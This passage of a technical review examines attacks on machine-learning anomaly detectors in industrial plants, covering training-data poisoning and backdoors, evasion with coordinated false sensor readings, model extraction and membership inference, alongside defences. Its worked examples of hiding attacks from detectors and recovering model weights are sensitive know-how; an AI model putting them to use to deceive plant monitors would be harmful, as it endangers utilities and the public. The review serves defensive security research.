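The experiment probably exaggerates this difference. SWaT records are one second apart, and Ozbek and colleagues split them at random for all the detectors except the LSTM autoencoder. An injected record may therefore come from a second or two before a test record in the same attack and be almost identical to it. This is realistic if an attacker plans to repeat an attack already in the archive, but much less so if the attack is new. For the LSTM autoencoder, the procedure even seems to allow injected records to come from the stretch of recording used to test it.

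Other features of the set-up make the results look better than a plant could expect. If someone has corrupted a historian, the validation data exported from it may be corrupt too, and a threshold set from that data may be wrong. A plant that has never recorded an attack has no labelled attacks to use in setting a threshold.

Similarity-targeted injection was often milder than random injection at low budgets, though LOF, KNN and ABOD failed under it as the budget rose. Feature noise had very little effect. These results are weak evidence about a skilled attacker, since random noise pushes readings in no particular direction and the similarity rule ignores how each detector works. Ozbek and colleagues also cite research from 2009 in which purpose-built poison distorted PCA detectors of unusual network traffic. PCA's good result on SWaT therefore shows that it tolerates crude contamination,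 but not that it resists an attacker who has studied it.

Isolation forest's performance didn't drop under poisoning, but it already missed 42% of attack records on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and SVM as a compromise, partly because they train in seconds, though these were also the only non-neural detectors they tuned. A plant that knows its archive is clean has a reason to choose LOF, which missed only 14% of attack records on clean data, but probably few plants can be sure that no more than 1% of their archive is corrupted.

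### Detectors that retrain themselves

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studied neural detectors that regularly retrain on new readings from the running plant. Plants have good reason to retrain, because the drift between two SWaT recordings was large enough to make a detector trained on the older one useless.

In this scenario, the attacker can't edit the historian but controls a sensor, for example by replacing it or sending false data down its cable. The controller and the detector receive the same false reading. Only readings that cause no alarm go into the next training set, so the attacker has to change them gradually. Kravchik and colleagues add two conditions to the two-level problem. The poison must stay below the alarm threshold, and normal data must also stay below it after retraining. They also assume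 that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

Their simpler algorithm starts from a normal signal and tries to move halfway to the planned attack. If this would cause an alarm, it tries a smaller step. Otherwise, it adds the signal to the poison, simulates retraining and continues from the new signal. The other algorithm works backwards through the training process to calculate how a small change in the poison would alter the finished model.

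Kravchik and colleagues tested both algorithms on seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank level. When the detector used only two successive readings, the simpler algorithm hid all seven attacks, with 1 to 11 poison samples each. A sample is a whole stretch of signal, not one reading. When the detector used 30 readings, the simpler algorithm hid six attacks and needed 5 to 39 samples. The more elaborate algorithm did no better on SWaT and hid only four attacks when the detector used 30 readings.

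The tested defences had few drawbacks. Lowering the alarm threshold made many attacks fail, and on SWaT it could be cut to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. Checking 30 readings instead of one reduced the F1 score only from 0.846 to 0.828. A third defence runs a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side and raises an alarm if either one does. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 samples to hide a large attack from the short-sequence detector, 5 for the long-sequence one and 62 for the pair.

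Many of their attacks also needed more poison than the original training data contained. Delivering that much would take so long that the plant might change and make the poison useless, or an operator might notice the odd readings. The experiments used recordings, so the water never responded to the false levels. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, added a simulated chemical plant whose controls do respond, and found this a serious obstacle for the attacker. A controller that acts on a false reading changes the process, which can expose the poison or weaken the attack.

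In the contamination that Ozbek and colleagues studied, someone with access to the archive can insert attack records all at once, without fooling a live detector, disturbing the process or knowing much about the model. The defences also differ. Locking down the historian would stop an insider from editing it, but would not stop false sensor readings, because the historian stores whatever the sensor sends.

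### Defences and what they need

Vassilev and colleagues review a long list of defences. Researchers tested many of them on images or office-network data, and a plant may lack what these defences require.

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each training example came from. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed the example since it was signed. These measures require a historian that logs every edit and equipment that can sign data near its source. Much plant equipment is too old to do either. A signature added at export proves only that the file hasn't changed since export.

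Sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training. One early method leaves out any example that makes the model less accurate when added. This requires a trusted test set with labelled attacks, which few plants have. Other methods remove outliers, but a plant's outliers include records of start-ups, storms and emergency repairs. A detector trained without storm data will raise false alarms during the next storm. Outlier removal also misses attack records that resemble normal operation. Sanitisation generally works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the poisoned examples are sparse.

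Robust training is meant to limit the influence of bad examples in the training data. A trimmed loss, for instance, ignores the examples that the model fits worst, though someone has to decide how many to ignore. Another approach divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote of their predictions. With 100 parts, ten bad records can corrupt at most ten models, so a clear majority stays sound. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of bad records grows. An attacker who can poison 1% of the SWaT data controls more than 2,700 records, enough to reach all 100 models. Robust training also requires control over the training process, which a plant gives up when it buys a finished model.

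Trigger detection looks for backdoors. Some methods search for the pattern that most reliably changes a model's output. They usually assume that the trigger is always in the same place, but GridTroj can spread its trigger over several stretches of past readings. Other methods examine the model's internals, which a vendor may refuse to reveal, and one of them requires training thousands of models for comparison. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, defenders cannot distinguish backdoors from natural features of the data without assuming something about the attack. For example, a pressure dip that always precedes a pump test is a useful feature, but it would also make a good trigger.

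Defences designed for forecasting models are very new. *TimeGuard* and *The Target Betrays the Trigger* each proposed one in 2026, and the first backdoor attack on such models dates from 2024.

Once someone has noticed an attack, poison forensics traces a bad output back to the training examples responsible. To do this, the plant needs an exact copy of the data used to train each version of the model. Storage is cheap, so this is one of the easier requirements to meet, but a data historian that compresses or overwrites old readings isn't enough by itself.

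### Why not attack the plant directly?

An attacker who can falsify sensors could overflow a tank without poisoning a detector first. Poisoning takes several weeks, can fail, and gives the plant more chances to discover the intrusion, so it makes little sense for an attacker who wants quick damage and doesn't mind being noticed.

It is weaker against someone who can write only to the historian. In a well-separated plant, that person can't open a valve, so corrupting a model may be the most harmful thing the access allows. The detector will also keep its blind spot after the contractor leaves the company, until someone retrains it on clean data.

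An attacker who controls a sensor may still want to poison the detector. If the attacker falsifies a tank level to cause an overflow, an unpoisoned detector would raise an alarm, and an operator could stop the pump. The attacker could try to disguise the false readings during the attack, but earlier work by Kravchik and Shabtai suggests that this is very hard for someone who controls only some of the sensors and wants a large physical effect. Poisoning the detector beforehand avoids that difficulty, but it helps the attacker much less if the tank has an independent high-level switch that the attacker can't reach.

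There is little evidence that anyone has poisoned the data or model a plant learns from. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. The cases they describe are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, and misleading samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from data that strangers could send them. A plant detector that retrains on every reading that didn't cause an alarm has the same weakness, although a water plant's level sensor is much harder for a stranger to reach than a Gmail inbox.

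## Evasion: false readings that a trained model accepts

An intruder who controls a tank's level sensor could also skip the weeks of poisoning and try to disguise the false readings during the attack. This is evasion (.022 in NIST's taxonomy), which changes only the model's input. Ozbek and colleagues note that most research on adversarial machine learning in industrial control systems has dealt with evasion rather than poisoning. There is therefore more evidence on evasion, although much of it again comes from small water testbeds.

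### The search for a useful change

Researchers usually write evasion as a search for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's output:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the true input, δ is the change, f is the model's output and ‖δ‖ is a measure of the change's size. The formula suits image recognition, where an attacker wants to make the classifier name the wrong object by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice.

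An attacker facing an anomaly detector wants one particular wrong output, which is silence. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, rewrote the problem for detectors that reconstruct each reading and raise an alarm when the average squared error is too large:

minimise (1/n) × Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))², using only changes that the attacker is able to make

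In this version, n is the number of readings and x̂ᵢ is the value the detector's model expects for reading i. The attack succeeds once the error falls below the alarm threshold, so the size of δ no longer matters in itself. If a tank is about to overflow at 95 cm and the screen shows a steady 50 cm, the change is large, but nobody in the control room can see the true level. The attacker only needs the 50 cm reading to be consistent with the pumps, the valves and the other sensors.

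### White-box, black-box and transfer attacks

A white-box attacker can calculate how the detector's error responds to each reading, then adjust the readings step by step until the alarm stops. A black-box attacker could try to learn from queries instead, but Erba and colleagues point out that a failed query in a plant may set off the alarm.

In a transfer attack, the attacker records normal readings and uses them to train a substitute for the real detector, unless they already have a copy of it. They then find false readings that the substitute or copy accepts and use them on the real detector. This often works, presumably because two models trained on data from the same plant learn much the same relationships.

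### Why a plant is not like a photograph

The two measures of change that matter most here are the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single reading, and the L0 norm, which is the number of readings changed. Suppose the level readings for four tanks are all 50 cm. Adding 1 cm to every reading gives an L∞ of 1 and an L0 of 4. Adding 30 cm to one reading gives an L∞ of 30 and an L0 of 1.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, argue that early research on industrial systems was wrong to borrow the L∞ limit from image recognition. Someone who edits a photograph controls every pixel and wants each one to change very little. In a plant, they argue, nobody can subtly adjust every sensor at once, but an intruder may well take over a few sensors and change their readings a lot. They therefore use L0, which limits how many readings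 change. In the example of the four tanks, a robustness test that allowed changes of up to 1 cm everywhere would exclude the 30 cm change that an intruder with a single sensor could make.

Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, makes a similar case for road sensors. A compromised sensor can report any value within its range, but a false reading is easy to reject if it doesn't fit the readings nearby, such as a jam reported while traffic flows freely on both sides. Zhang's attack therefore imitates a real jam, which builds up gradually and spreads to neighbouring roads. The attacker's aim is local, such as diverting drivers from one route. In Zhang's tests, the forecasting error on the targeted roads rose several-fold while the average over the whole network barely moved, so a robustness score based on that average would have missed the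 attack.

Sensor readings in a plant are even more closely related than those on roads. A tank can't fill while its inlet valve is shut, and a running pump produces a flow. An intruder who falsifies one of these readings has to keep it consistent with all the others over time and work out each false value before the next sample is due.

L0 also has a weakness: the number of sensors altered can be a poor measure of an attack's difficulty. Many sensors report through the same PLC, so an intruder who takes over one PLC can alter all their readings. Someone who controls the central SCADA server may be able to rewrite every reading in the plant.

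L∞ is also reasonable in some cases. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a classifier that helps align a component of a particle accelerator. The paper sets a separate L∞ limit for each of two input channels, based on measurement noise. This is closer to a test against unlucky noise than against an intruder, so a small change everywhere is the right thing to try.

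### Moving an estimate without raising an alarm

The best-known example of consistent false data comes from electricity grids. Grid operators can't measure everything directly, so their software estimates the state of the grid from many imperfect measurements. It then calculates the residual, the difference between the actual measurements and the values expected from the estimate, and reports bad data if the residual is too large. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker can shift the estimate without changing the residual.

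Suppose three sensors measure one unknown quantity. Two of them read it directly and the third reads twice its value, so their weights are 1, 1 and 2. They report 10.1, 9.9 and 20.0. The least-squares estimate multiplies each reading by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the squared weights:

(1 × 10.1 + 1 × 9.9 + 2 × 20.0) ÷ (1² + 1² + 2²) = 60 ÷ 6 = 10

With a true value of 10, the sensors should have read 10, 10 and 20. The residuals are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 0.14.

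| Change by the attacker | Readings | Estimate | Residual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 20.0 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Add 2, 2 and 4 | 12.1, 11.9, 24.0 | 12 | 0.14 |
| Add 2 to the first sensor only | 12.1, 9.9, 20.0 | 10.33 | 1.94 |

If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the change to one sensor causes an alarm, but the larger, coordinated change does not. In general, if H is the list of weights, an attacker can add H × c to the readings for any number c. This moves the estimate by c and leaves the residual the same.

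The attacker needs to know the weights and control all three sensors. If the attacker can't change the third sensor's reading, 2c must be 0, and the attacker can't move the estimate without altering the residual. One protected sensor is enough here because there is only one unknown. In a real grid with many unknowns, the operator has to protect at least as many well-placed sensors as there are unknowns to rule out this attack.

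Engineers derived this detector's weights from the layout of the grid, and no part of it was trained on data, so the attack falls outside NIST's taxonomy. If the utility replaced the formula with a neural network trained on data from its historian, the same three false readings would count as evasion under NISTAML.022, although the attacker would be doing the same thing and the utility would need to protect the same sensor. An operator who looks for threats only in the list of NISTAML numbers would overlook the attack on the original formula. The network would also have little chance of doing better on these readings alone, because the sensors could report 12.1, 11.9 and 24.0 if the quantity really were 12.

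Control engineers have studied such attacks on conventional detectors in detail. According to the review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), if the underlying process is unstable, an attacker can in theory increase the error in the estimate without limit and without being detected.

### Two early studies of water systems

Erba and colleagues tested evasion on a simulated water-distribution network with 43 variables and on 82 sensors from WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed at the same Singapore university as SWaT. Their main target was an autoencoder trained on normal data. On undisguised attacks, its recall was 0.60 for the simulated network and 0.68 for WADI.

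Researchers tried three ways of hiding the attacks already in the data. Replay sends old normal readings from the same time of day. The iterative method, which is white-box, repeatedly changes the reading with the largest error. The black-box method trains a second autoencoder on recorded normal data and uses it to make suspicious readings look normal.

| Method | Sensors the attacker controls | Recall on simulated network | Recall on WADI |
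|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | All | 0 | 0.07 |
| Iterative, white-box | All | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Autoencoder, black-box | All | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay | Those on one PLC | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Iterative, white-box | Those on one PLC | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Autoencoder, black-box | Those on one PLC | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replay worked best when the attacker could replace every reading, which took no computation and no knowledge of the detector. It was much less reliable when some live readings remained that were inconsistent with the recording. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails if the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors, but their own results are more mixed. In one experiment on the simulated network, partial replay caused extra alarms until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 variables. But replaying the readings from a single PLC cut recall to 0.36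 on the same network, and on WADI replay helped the attacker with as few as three well-chosen sensors. The result seems to depend heavily on which sensors the attacker controls.

They also ran the detector live on WADI while they manipulated pumps and valves in five ways. It caught four of the five undisguised manipulations and none of the disguised ones. The test shows that an attacker can disguise readings fast enough to fool the detector on a running plant. It doesn't show that altering a few sensors' readings would be enough there, because the attacker was allowed to rewrite every reading.

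In the other study, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, asked how few sensors an attacker would need. They trained a neural detector on SWaT to predict each reading from the previous ones, and then tried to hide the 34 attacks in the recordings. (The dataset has 36, but they merged two pairs that ran back to back.)

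When the detector monitored 12 flow and level sensors, it caught 24 of the attacks. Zizzo and colleagues hid 23 of those by falsifying readings from an average of 2.87 sensors. When it also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 items, it caught 29 attacks, and they hid 27 by falsifying an average of 3.74 items. Hiding attacks by replay took an average of 10.26 items. Attacks that disturbed many readings were harder to hide. With 12 sensors, hiding an attack that showed up on six or more required falsifying an average of 5.63 sensors, compared with 1.4 for the others.

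A forecasting detector is also difficult to attack because it checks each false reading and then uses it to make the next forecast. An adjustment that hides the attack at one moment can therefore expose it at the next. Simple attack methods that work on images often made the forecast error larger.

These small numbers come from tests that favored the attacker, who had the detector itself and a model of the plant accurate enough to predict everything except sensor noise. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a new detector on the same data with the same design, only 18 of the 23 disguised attacks with 12 sensors and 15 of the 27 with all 26 items still got past it. Retraining alone exposed some of the attacks, but too few to be a reliable defense.

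In both studies, the attacker could also send false data to the detector without affecting the controllers. In earlier work that Zizzo and colleagues cite, the same false readings went to both the detector and the controllers, and even an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and the plant's future behavior failed. A plant could therefore connect its detector to the same signals that its controllers use, instead of to a copy that passes through several other computers.

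### Delayed messages and a real plant

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, attacked neural detectors on a testbed where an industrial Siemens controller manages the mixing of liquids from two tanks in a third. The attacker delayed messages between the controller and the valves without falsifying any readings. In a simulation, two programs learned by trial and error when to cause delays to try to wear out the valves and spoil the mixture without raising an alarm. The team then tested the learned attack on the physical equipment.

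Random delays were easy to detect, but learned delays were much harder, especially when the attacker knew something about the detectors. The table gives the range of recall across five kinds of neural detector. The learned delays in it follow the more cautious of two strategies. The last column shows recall after adversarial training, in which the detectors train on examples of the attack.

| Attack | Recall | Recall after adversarial training |
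|---|---|---|
| Random delays | 0.84 to 0.99 | Not reported |
| Learned delays, black-box | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Learned delays, gray-box | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Learned delays, white-box | 0.001 or less | 0.05 to 0.07 |

The black-box result is worse for the defender than it looks, because only about half of the alarms were real, compared with at least 82% under random delays. But the cautious strategy made the process only about 3% inaccurate. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on fast machinery and safety loops, where even a delay of milliseconds may be obvious.

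*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) also describes an attack that changes the timing of network data and leaves the values intact. Defences that authenticate only values would miss it. A late reading still passes a digital signature check unless the signature also covers a time and the receiver checks that time.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 ordinary detectors on disturbances that were not optimised to fool them. Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance, such as slow sensor drift or small set-point changes that look like an operator's work, to data from a simulated chemical process and to recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Each detector could wrongly flag only 0.1% of normal samples, which is about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

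In the simulation, the best neural detector flagged at least 89% of the disturbed samples for two of the seven disturbances. On the real facility, neither of the two neural detectors flagged more than 12% for any of the nine disturbances, while the best conventional statistical detector flagged all the disturbed samples for seven of them. These are shares of samples, so a detector with a low score might still notice a long disturbance eventually. The two processes also differ in other ways, and Blakely doesn't attribute the gap to simulation alone. Still, a utility that bought a neural detector based on simulated results could find that it performs much worse in a real plant, even when no one is trying to evade it.

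None of the ten detectors that Blakely could score at this alarm rate flagged replayed readings. One detector, which measured sudden changes, also missed constant offsets. It scored a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always shows some noise. A detector based on principal component analysis separated the frozen sensor from normal data perfectly, so running two detectors helps most when they measure different things.

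### Adversarial training

Erba and colleagues thought that adversarial training could not apply to plant detectors that learn only from normal data, because the defender has no examples of attacks. Later researchers generated the missing examples in a simulation.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo trained a simulated attacker and a group of three detectors against each other in turns. On a simulated chemical plant, the detectors' F1 score on the attacker's stealthiest attack rose from 0.65 to 0.89, and the time to detection fell from more than 20 minutes to three and a half. But the detectors had trained on attacks from the same attacker. The researchers concede that the improvement is partly to be expected, and reply that their aim is a process that keeps finding weaknesses. This is a fair defence of the method for that purpose, but the 0.89 is weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch an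 attacker that behaves differently.

Pasikhani and colleagues tested something closer to this. They combined three detectors with adjustable thresholds and a filter that cleans the inputs, and average recall was 0.39. Adversarial training raised it to 0.49 against a fixed attacker but only to 0.45 against one that adapted. Their best combination reached 0.52, so it still missed nearly half of the attack data. As the earlier table shows, adversarial training on its own barely helped against an attacker who knew the detector completely.

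Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on unaltered data. In Zhang's traffic example, false readings that imitate a jam describe a possible state of the road, so a model that learns to ignore them also learns to ignore some real jams. A plant detector could similarly learn to discount readings from a real pump failure. The other main drawbacks are the need to build a realistic simulation of the plant and to repeat the training whenever the plant changes. Once trained, the model usually runs as fast as before.

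### Certified smoothing

Adversarial training offers no guarantee. Randomised smoothing does, within limits. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of the copies give the winning answer, no change smaller than this radius can alter the vote:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

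Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. For example, if the noise on level readings is 1 cm and 99% of the copies agree, the radius is about 2.3 cm. The radius applies to the combined change across all the readings, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an intruder reports 50 cm instead of 95 cm, the change is far outside the radius. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides small leaks and slow drifts from the model.

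Smoothing is slow as well. A detector that takes 5 milliseconds to run once needs 5 seconds to process 1,000 copies. That is acceptable if the detector decides every 30 seconds, but too slow for a control loop that repeats every few milliseconds.

A different version, which fits the L0 picture better, hides most of the sensors at random instead of adding noise, and takes a vote over many partial views. Suppose each vote uses 3 of 12 sensors. There are 220 possible groups of three, and if an intruder falsifies two sensors, at least one of them appears in 100 groups, or about 45%. If more than 95.5% of the groups would raise the alarm on honest readings, a majority will still do so whatever the intruder reports. With three false sensors, the number of affected groups rises to 136, or 62%, and no guarantee is possible. Zizzo and colleagues needed 2.87 of 12 sensors on average, so the guarantee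 would fail at about the point where their attacks began to work. Smaller groups tolerate more false sensors, but a model given only two sensors at a time can't check how a whole tank behaves.

Few researchers have produced guarantees for sensor data. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) calls certification "thin" and cites only one such guarantee, which measures how far an attacker shifts a signal in time and uses no physical law.

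### Checks based on physics

Defenders can use physical laws to check sensor readings without relying on training data. If water flows into a tank with a base of 2 m² at 10 litres a second and none flows out, the level must rise by 50 cm in 100 seconds. If the level reading stays flat, the level sensor or a flow sensor is wrong, or the tank is leaking. To pass this check, an intruder has to falsify the flow sensors too, and then perhaps the sensors in the next tank.

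Such a check takes almost no computing time, but an engineer has to write down the relationship and choose a tolerance, because real meters are inaccurate and real pipes leak. An attacker can exploit this tolerance. If a check allows an error of 1 cm a minute and looks at each minute separately, an attacker can build up an error of 60 cm in an hour. A check that adds up the errors over time prevents most of this, but ordinary meter errors can also add up and trigger a false alarm.

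*ConfGuard* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that plan maintenance. It compares what the agent relies on with a calibrated physical model of the equipment, and it limits how much damage an attacker who adapts to the check can do. The operator can choose the false-alarm rate, and a statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold from past errors on normal data. With 1,000 past errors, a threshold just below the tenth largest would flag about 1% of normal cases. The rate stays accurate only while new data resembles the old, so drift is a problem here too.

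Zhang's defence, VetTraffic, combines a physical check with a learned model. It scores each road sensor by how far its readings differ from its neighbours' and from its own recent readings, and passes the score to the forecasting model as an extra input. The model can then give less weight to a suspicious sensor without discarding its reading. Against an attacker who knew the whole system, VetTraffic beat the best adversarial training in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered data. It helped most against an attack that neither defence had trained on.

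Attackers can use the same physics. Zhang's false jam is hard to reject because it matches how traffic behaves, and *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins* lists several other recent attacks that keep the readings consistent with one another. The paper also notes that nobody had measured how much a strict conservation law reduces an attacker's options.

No check of this kind can catch false readings that satisfy every equation, such as the 12.1, 11.9 and 24.0 in the grid example. To catch those, the operator needs a sensor that the intruder can't reach, or a way to test whether the readings are live. The operator could, for example, make small, random adjustments to a valve and see whether the sensors respond. A replayed recording won't show the response, though an attacker with a good model of the plant might fake it. Erba and colleagues left this defence out of their study by assuming that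 the control centre only receives readings. Each adjustment would also disturb the process slightly, so engineers would first have to establish that it was safe.

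## Extraction: learning a plant's model or data from its outputs

An attacker may be able to build a copy of the plant's detector from its outputs, then test false readings on the copy. The outputs can also reveal something about the training data. The four attacks differ in what the attacker has to send and what they get back.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | What comes back | What the attacker learns |
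|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Many sets of readings | Estimates, scores or alarms | The model's parameters, or a substitute that behaves much like it |
| Reconstruction | Queries, or nothing if the attacker already has the model | Outputs or parameters | Approximate training records |
| Membership inference | A record the attacker already has | The model's output for that record | Whether the record was in the training data |
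| Property inference | Many ordinary queries | Labels or probabilities | A fact about the whole training set, such as how often a backup pump was running |

### A water-quality model with 45 unknowns

Suppose a vendor sells a model that estimates water quality from 44 sensor readings. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

estimate = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₄x₄₄

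The 44 weights and the constant b are secret, so there are 45 unknowns. An attacker who can send any readings first sends 44 zeros, and the answer is b. Next, the attacker changes the first reading to 1. If the answer rises from 2.0 to 2.3, then w₁ is 0.3. Another 43 queries give the other weights. Any 45 queries will do if they are independent, meaning that the attacker couldn't have calculated any of the answers from the others. With only 44 queries, infinitely many models would fit.

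*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) introduced this attack and demonstrated it on models that turn a sum like this one into a probability. The attack took 41 queries on average and would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. Vassilev and colleagues cite a later finding that exact copies are impossible. That finding presumably applies to more complex models, where different parameters can produce identical outputs, since only one set of weights fits the water-quality model's answers.

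Rounding makes the attack less accurate. If the model rounds its answers to the nearest 0.1, each answer can be off by up to 0.05, and the difference between two answers by up to 0.1. The attacker then knows only that w₁ is between 0.2 and 0.4. But the attacker can set the first reading to 100 instead of 1, which makes the estimate of w₁ accurate to within 0.001. Rounding is therefore a much better defence if the model also rejects readings outside the sensor's normal range.

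An attacker can average out random noise in the answers by repeating queries. Sending each query 100 times cuts the typical error to a tenth, but takes 4,500 queries instead of 45. The defender can prevent this by adding the same noise each time a query is repeated, though the attacker may get around that by varying the readings slightly.

A limit of 10 queries a day would delay the 45-query attack by less than a week. It does more to protect a neural network, which usually has far more unknowns and no simple equations to solve. In the 2016 experiments, copying a small network with 2,225 parameters almost perfectly took 11,125 queries, which would take three years at 10 a day. But a copy that agreed with the original on 98% of test cases took only 1,112 queries, or about four months. This network also returned a probability for each of five classes, so each query revealed much more than it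 would from a detector that returns only "alarm" or "no alarm".

An intruder who can watch the model but can't choose its inputs may not be able to work out every weight. For example, two flow meters on the same pipe nearly always agree, so the intruder can work out only the sum of their weights. A copy built from these observations will predict the model's everyday estimates well, but not its estimates once the intruder falsifies one of the meters.

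### Learning about the training data

Membership inference works because models usually fit their training data better than other data. An attacker who has a record of a customer's electricity use can send the first part to a forecasting model and compare the forecast with the rest of the record. An unusually small error suggests that the model was trained on this record. To judge what is unusual, the attacker trains imitations of the model, called shadow models, some with the record and some without it.

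In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a property of the training data, such as the share of records with the backup pump running. The attacker can train shadow models on datasets that differ in that property and see which ones the real model most resembles.

Reconstruction often starts with random data, which attackers adjust until it produces the result they observed. *SecFD-FL* (2026) tests this on federated forecasting of electric-vehicle charging. The attacker intercepts one participant's model update, then adjusts made-up charging data for 300 rounds to find data that would have produced the same update. The paper's defence, secure aggregation, masks each update so that the server can read only the total.

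Reconstructing records from a finished model is harder. According to Vassilev and colleagues, one well-known method produces a typical example of a class rather than a real record, and another assumes that the attacker knows all the other training data. But some models make reconstruction unnecessary because they store their training records. Anyone who steals the model file of a nearest-neighbour detector, for example, also gets the plant's past readings.

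### What a thief would want from a plant

CISA and its partners ask operators to protect engineering configuration data and plant measurements in particular. Configuration data, such as network diagrams and safety documents, stays valuable for years. Measurements such as pressures, voltages and flow rates are short-lived, but a model trained on them may retain their patterns for much longer. Normal operating ranges help an attacker choose believable false readings. Load patterns show when a failure would do the most harm, and a maintenance model's forecasts could show which pump is already weak.

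An attacker with a copy of the detector can easily find its alarm thresholds. If the threshold for a tank level lies between 0 and 100 cm, the attacker tries 50 cm, then 25 or 75, and halves the range each time. Ten tests narrow the range to about 0.1 cm. On the live detector, some of those tests would probably set off the alarm.

Whether a single record was in a model's training data matters less in a plant than in medicine. If a medical study covers only patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone took part reveals the diagnosis. An attacker can already assume that a water utility trained its detector on its own readings, and learns almost nothing by confirming that last Tuesday's tank level was among them. Membership matters more when the records describe customers, or when several companies train a model together and one of them has kept an incident secret. A property of the whole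 dataset could be more useful to a saboteur. For example, if the backup pump was running in a third of the records, the main pump may be unreliable.

Collecting data for AI also creates a target. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to create "a more targeted engineering impact". For example, an attacker with a database of pressures, pump schedules and past alarms for a whole region could work out which pumping station the others can't replace. An intruder who gets into that database doesn't need to extract anything from a model, so the database deserves protection before the model's outputs.

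### Experiments on grid and sensor data

The evidence on extraction from industrial models is limited. The most common extraction attacks train a substitute model, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, 2025) found that the largest group of these attacks targets image classifiers. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 used grid or sensor data, all of it simulated or recorded.

The study most relevant to plant detectors is *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which copied a detector that locates attacked power lines. It simulated two grids, with 30 and 118 buses (the points where lines meet). The attacker had local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs, but never queried the detector, so a query limit would have made no difference. The copies agreed with the detector on 88% of decisions for the smaller grid and 89% for the larger. False data prepared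 on the copies lowered the real detector's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.52 on the smaller grid and from 0.75 to 0.63 on the larger. The attacker did need the detector's confidence scores, which the study assumes someone could intercept.

Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, tried to steal a classifier of engine-sensor recordings through a compromised field device that saw only the predicted label. The copy was about 57% accurate, or 62% with twice as many queries, compared with about 72% for the original. The original's accuracy was mediocre and the copy's was poor, since guessing between the two classes of recordings would score about 50%.

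Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*. They trained models on the hourly electricity use of 20 Portuguese customers and tried to tell those customers apart from 20 others. The paper calls them households, but their average loads work out to 50 kilowatts or more, which suggests they are businesses. The results here are for the more accurate of two forecasting models.

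| What the attacker tries to identify | False accusations allowed | Success with data from the same 40 customers | Success with data from other customers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 0.1% | 6.66% | 0.89% |
| A whole customer | None | 73% | 13% |

Each figure is for the most successful attack in that setting. Many weak clues about single records combine into strong evidence about the customer, so testing only single records would greatly understate the risk. But the 73% figure depends on the attacker already having data from those customers, and with only 20 outsiders in each run, the absence of false accusations is weak evidence that they are rare. The attacks also became less successful when the model was trained on data from more customers.

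### Exposure in three kinds of deployment

Exposure depends heavily on where the model runs. This is an inference from who can reach the model, since these experiments did not measure how exposure varies by location.

| Deployment | Likely route for the attacker | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated controller | Physical access, or buying the same controller | No remote queries |
| Vendor's cloud service | A customer's account, or access to the vendor's own systems | Query limits and logs, if the vendor has them |
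| Remote-maintenance portal | A technician's stolen login | Login checks and monitoring of sessions |

An isolated controller is the least exposed, but isolation offers little protection if the vendor ships the same model in every unit, because an attacker can buy one and query it without limit. A model that the plant has retrained on its own data is safer from this attack. Someone who gets close to the hardware may not need queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered simple neural networks from a device's electromagnetic emissions.

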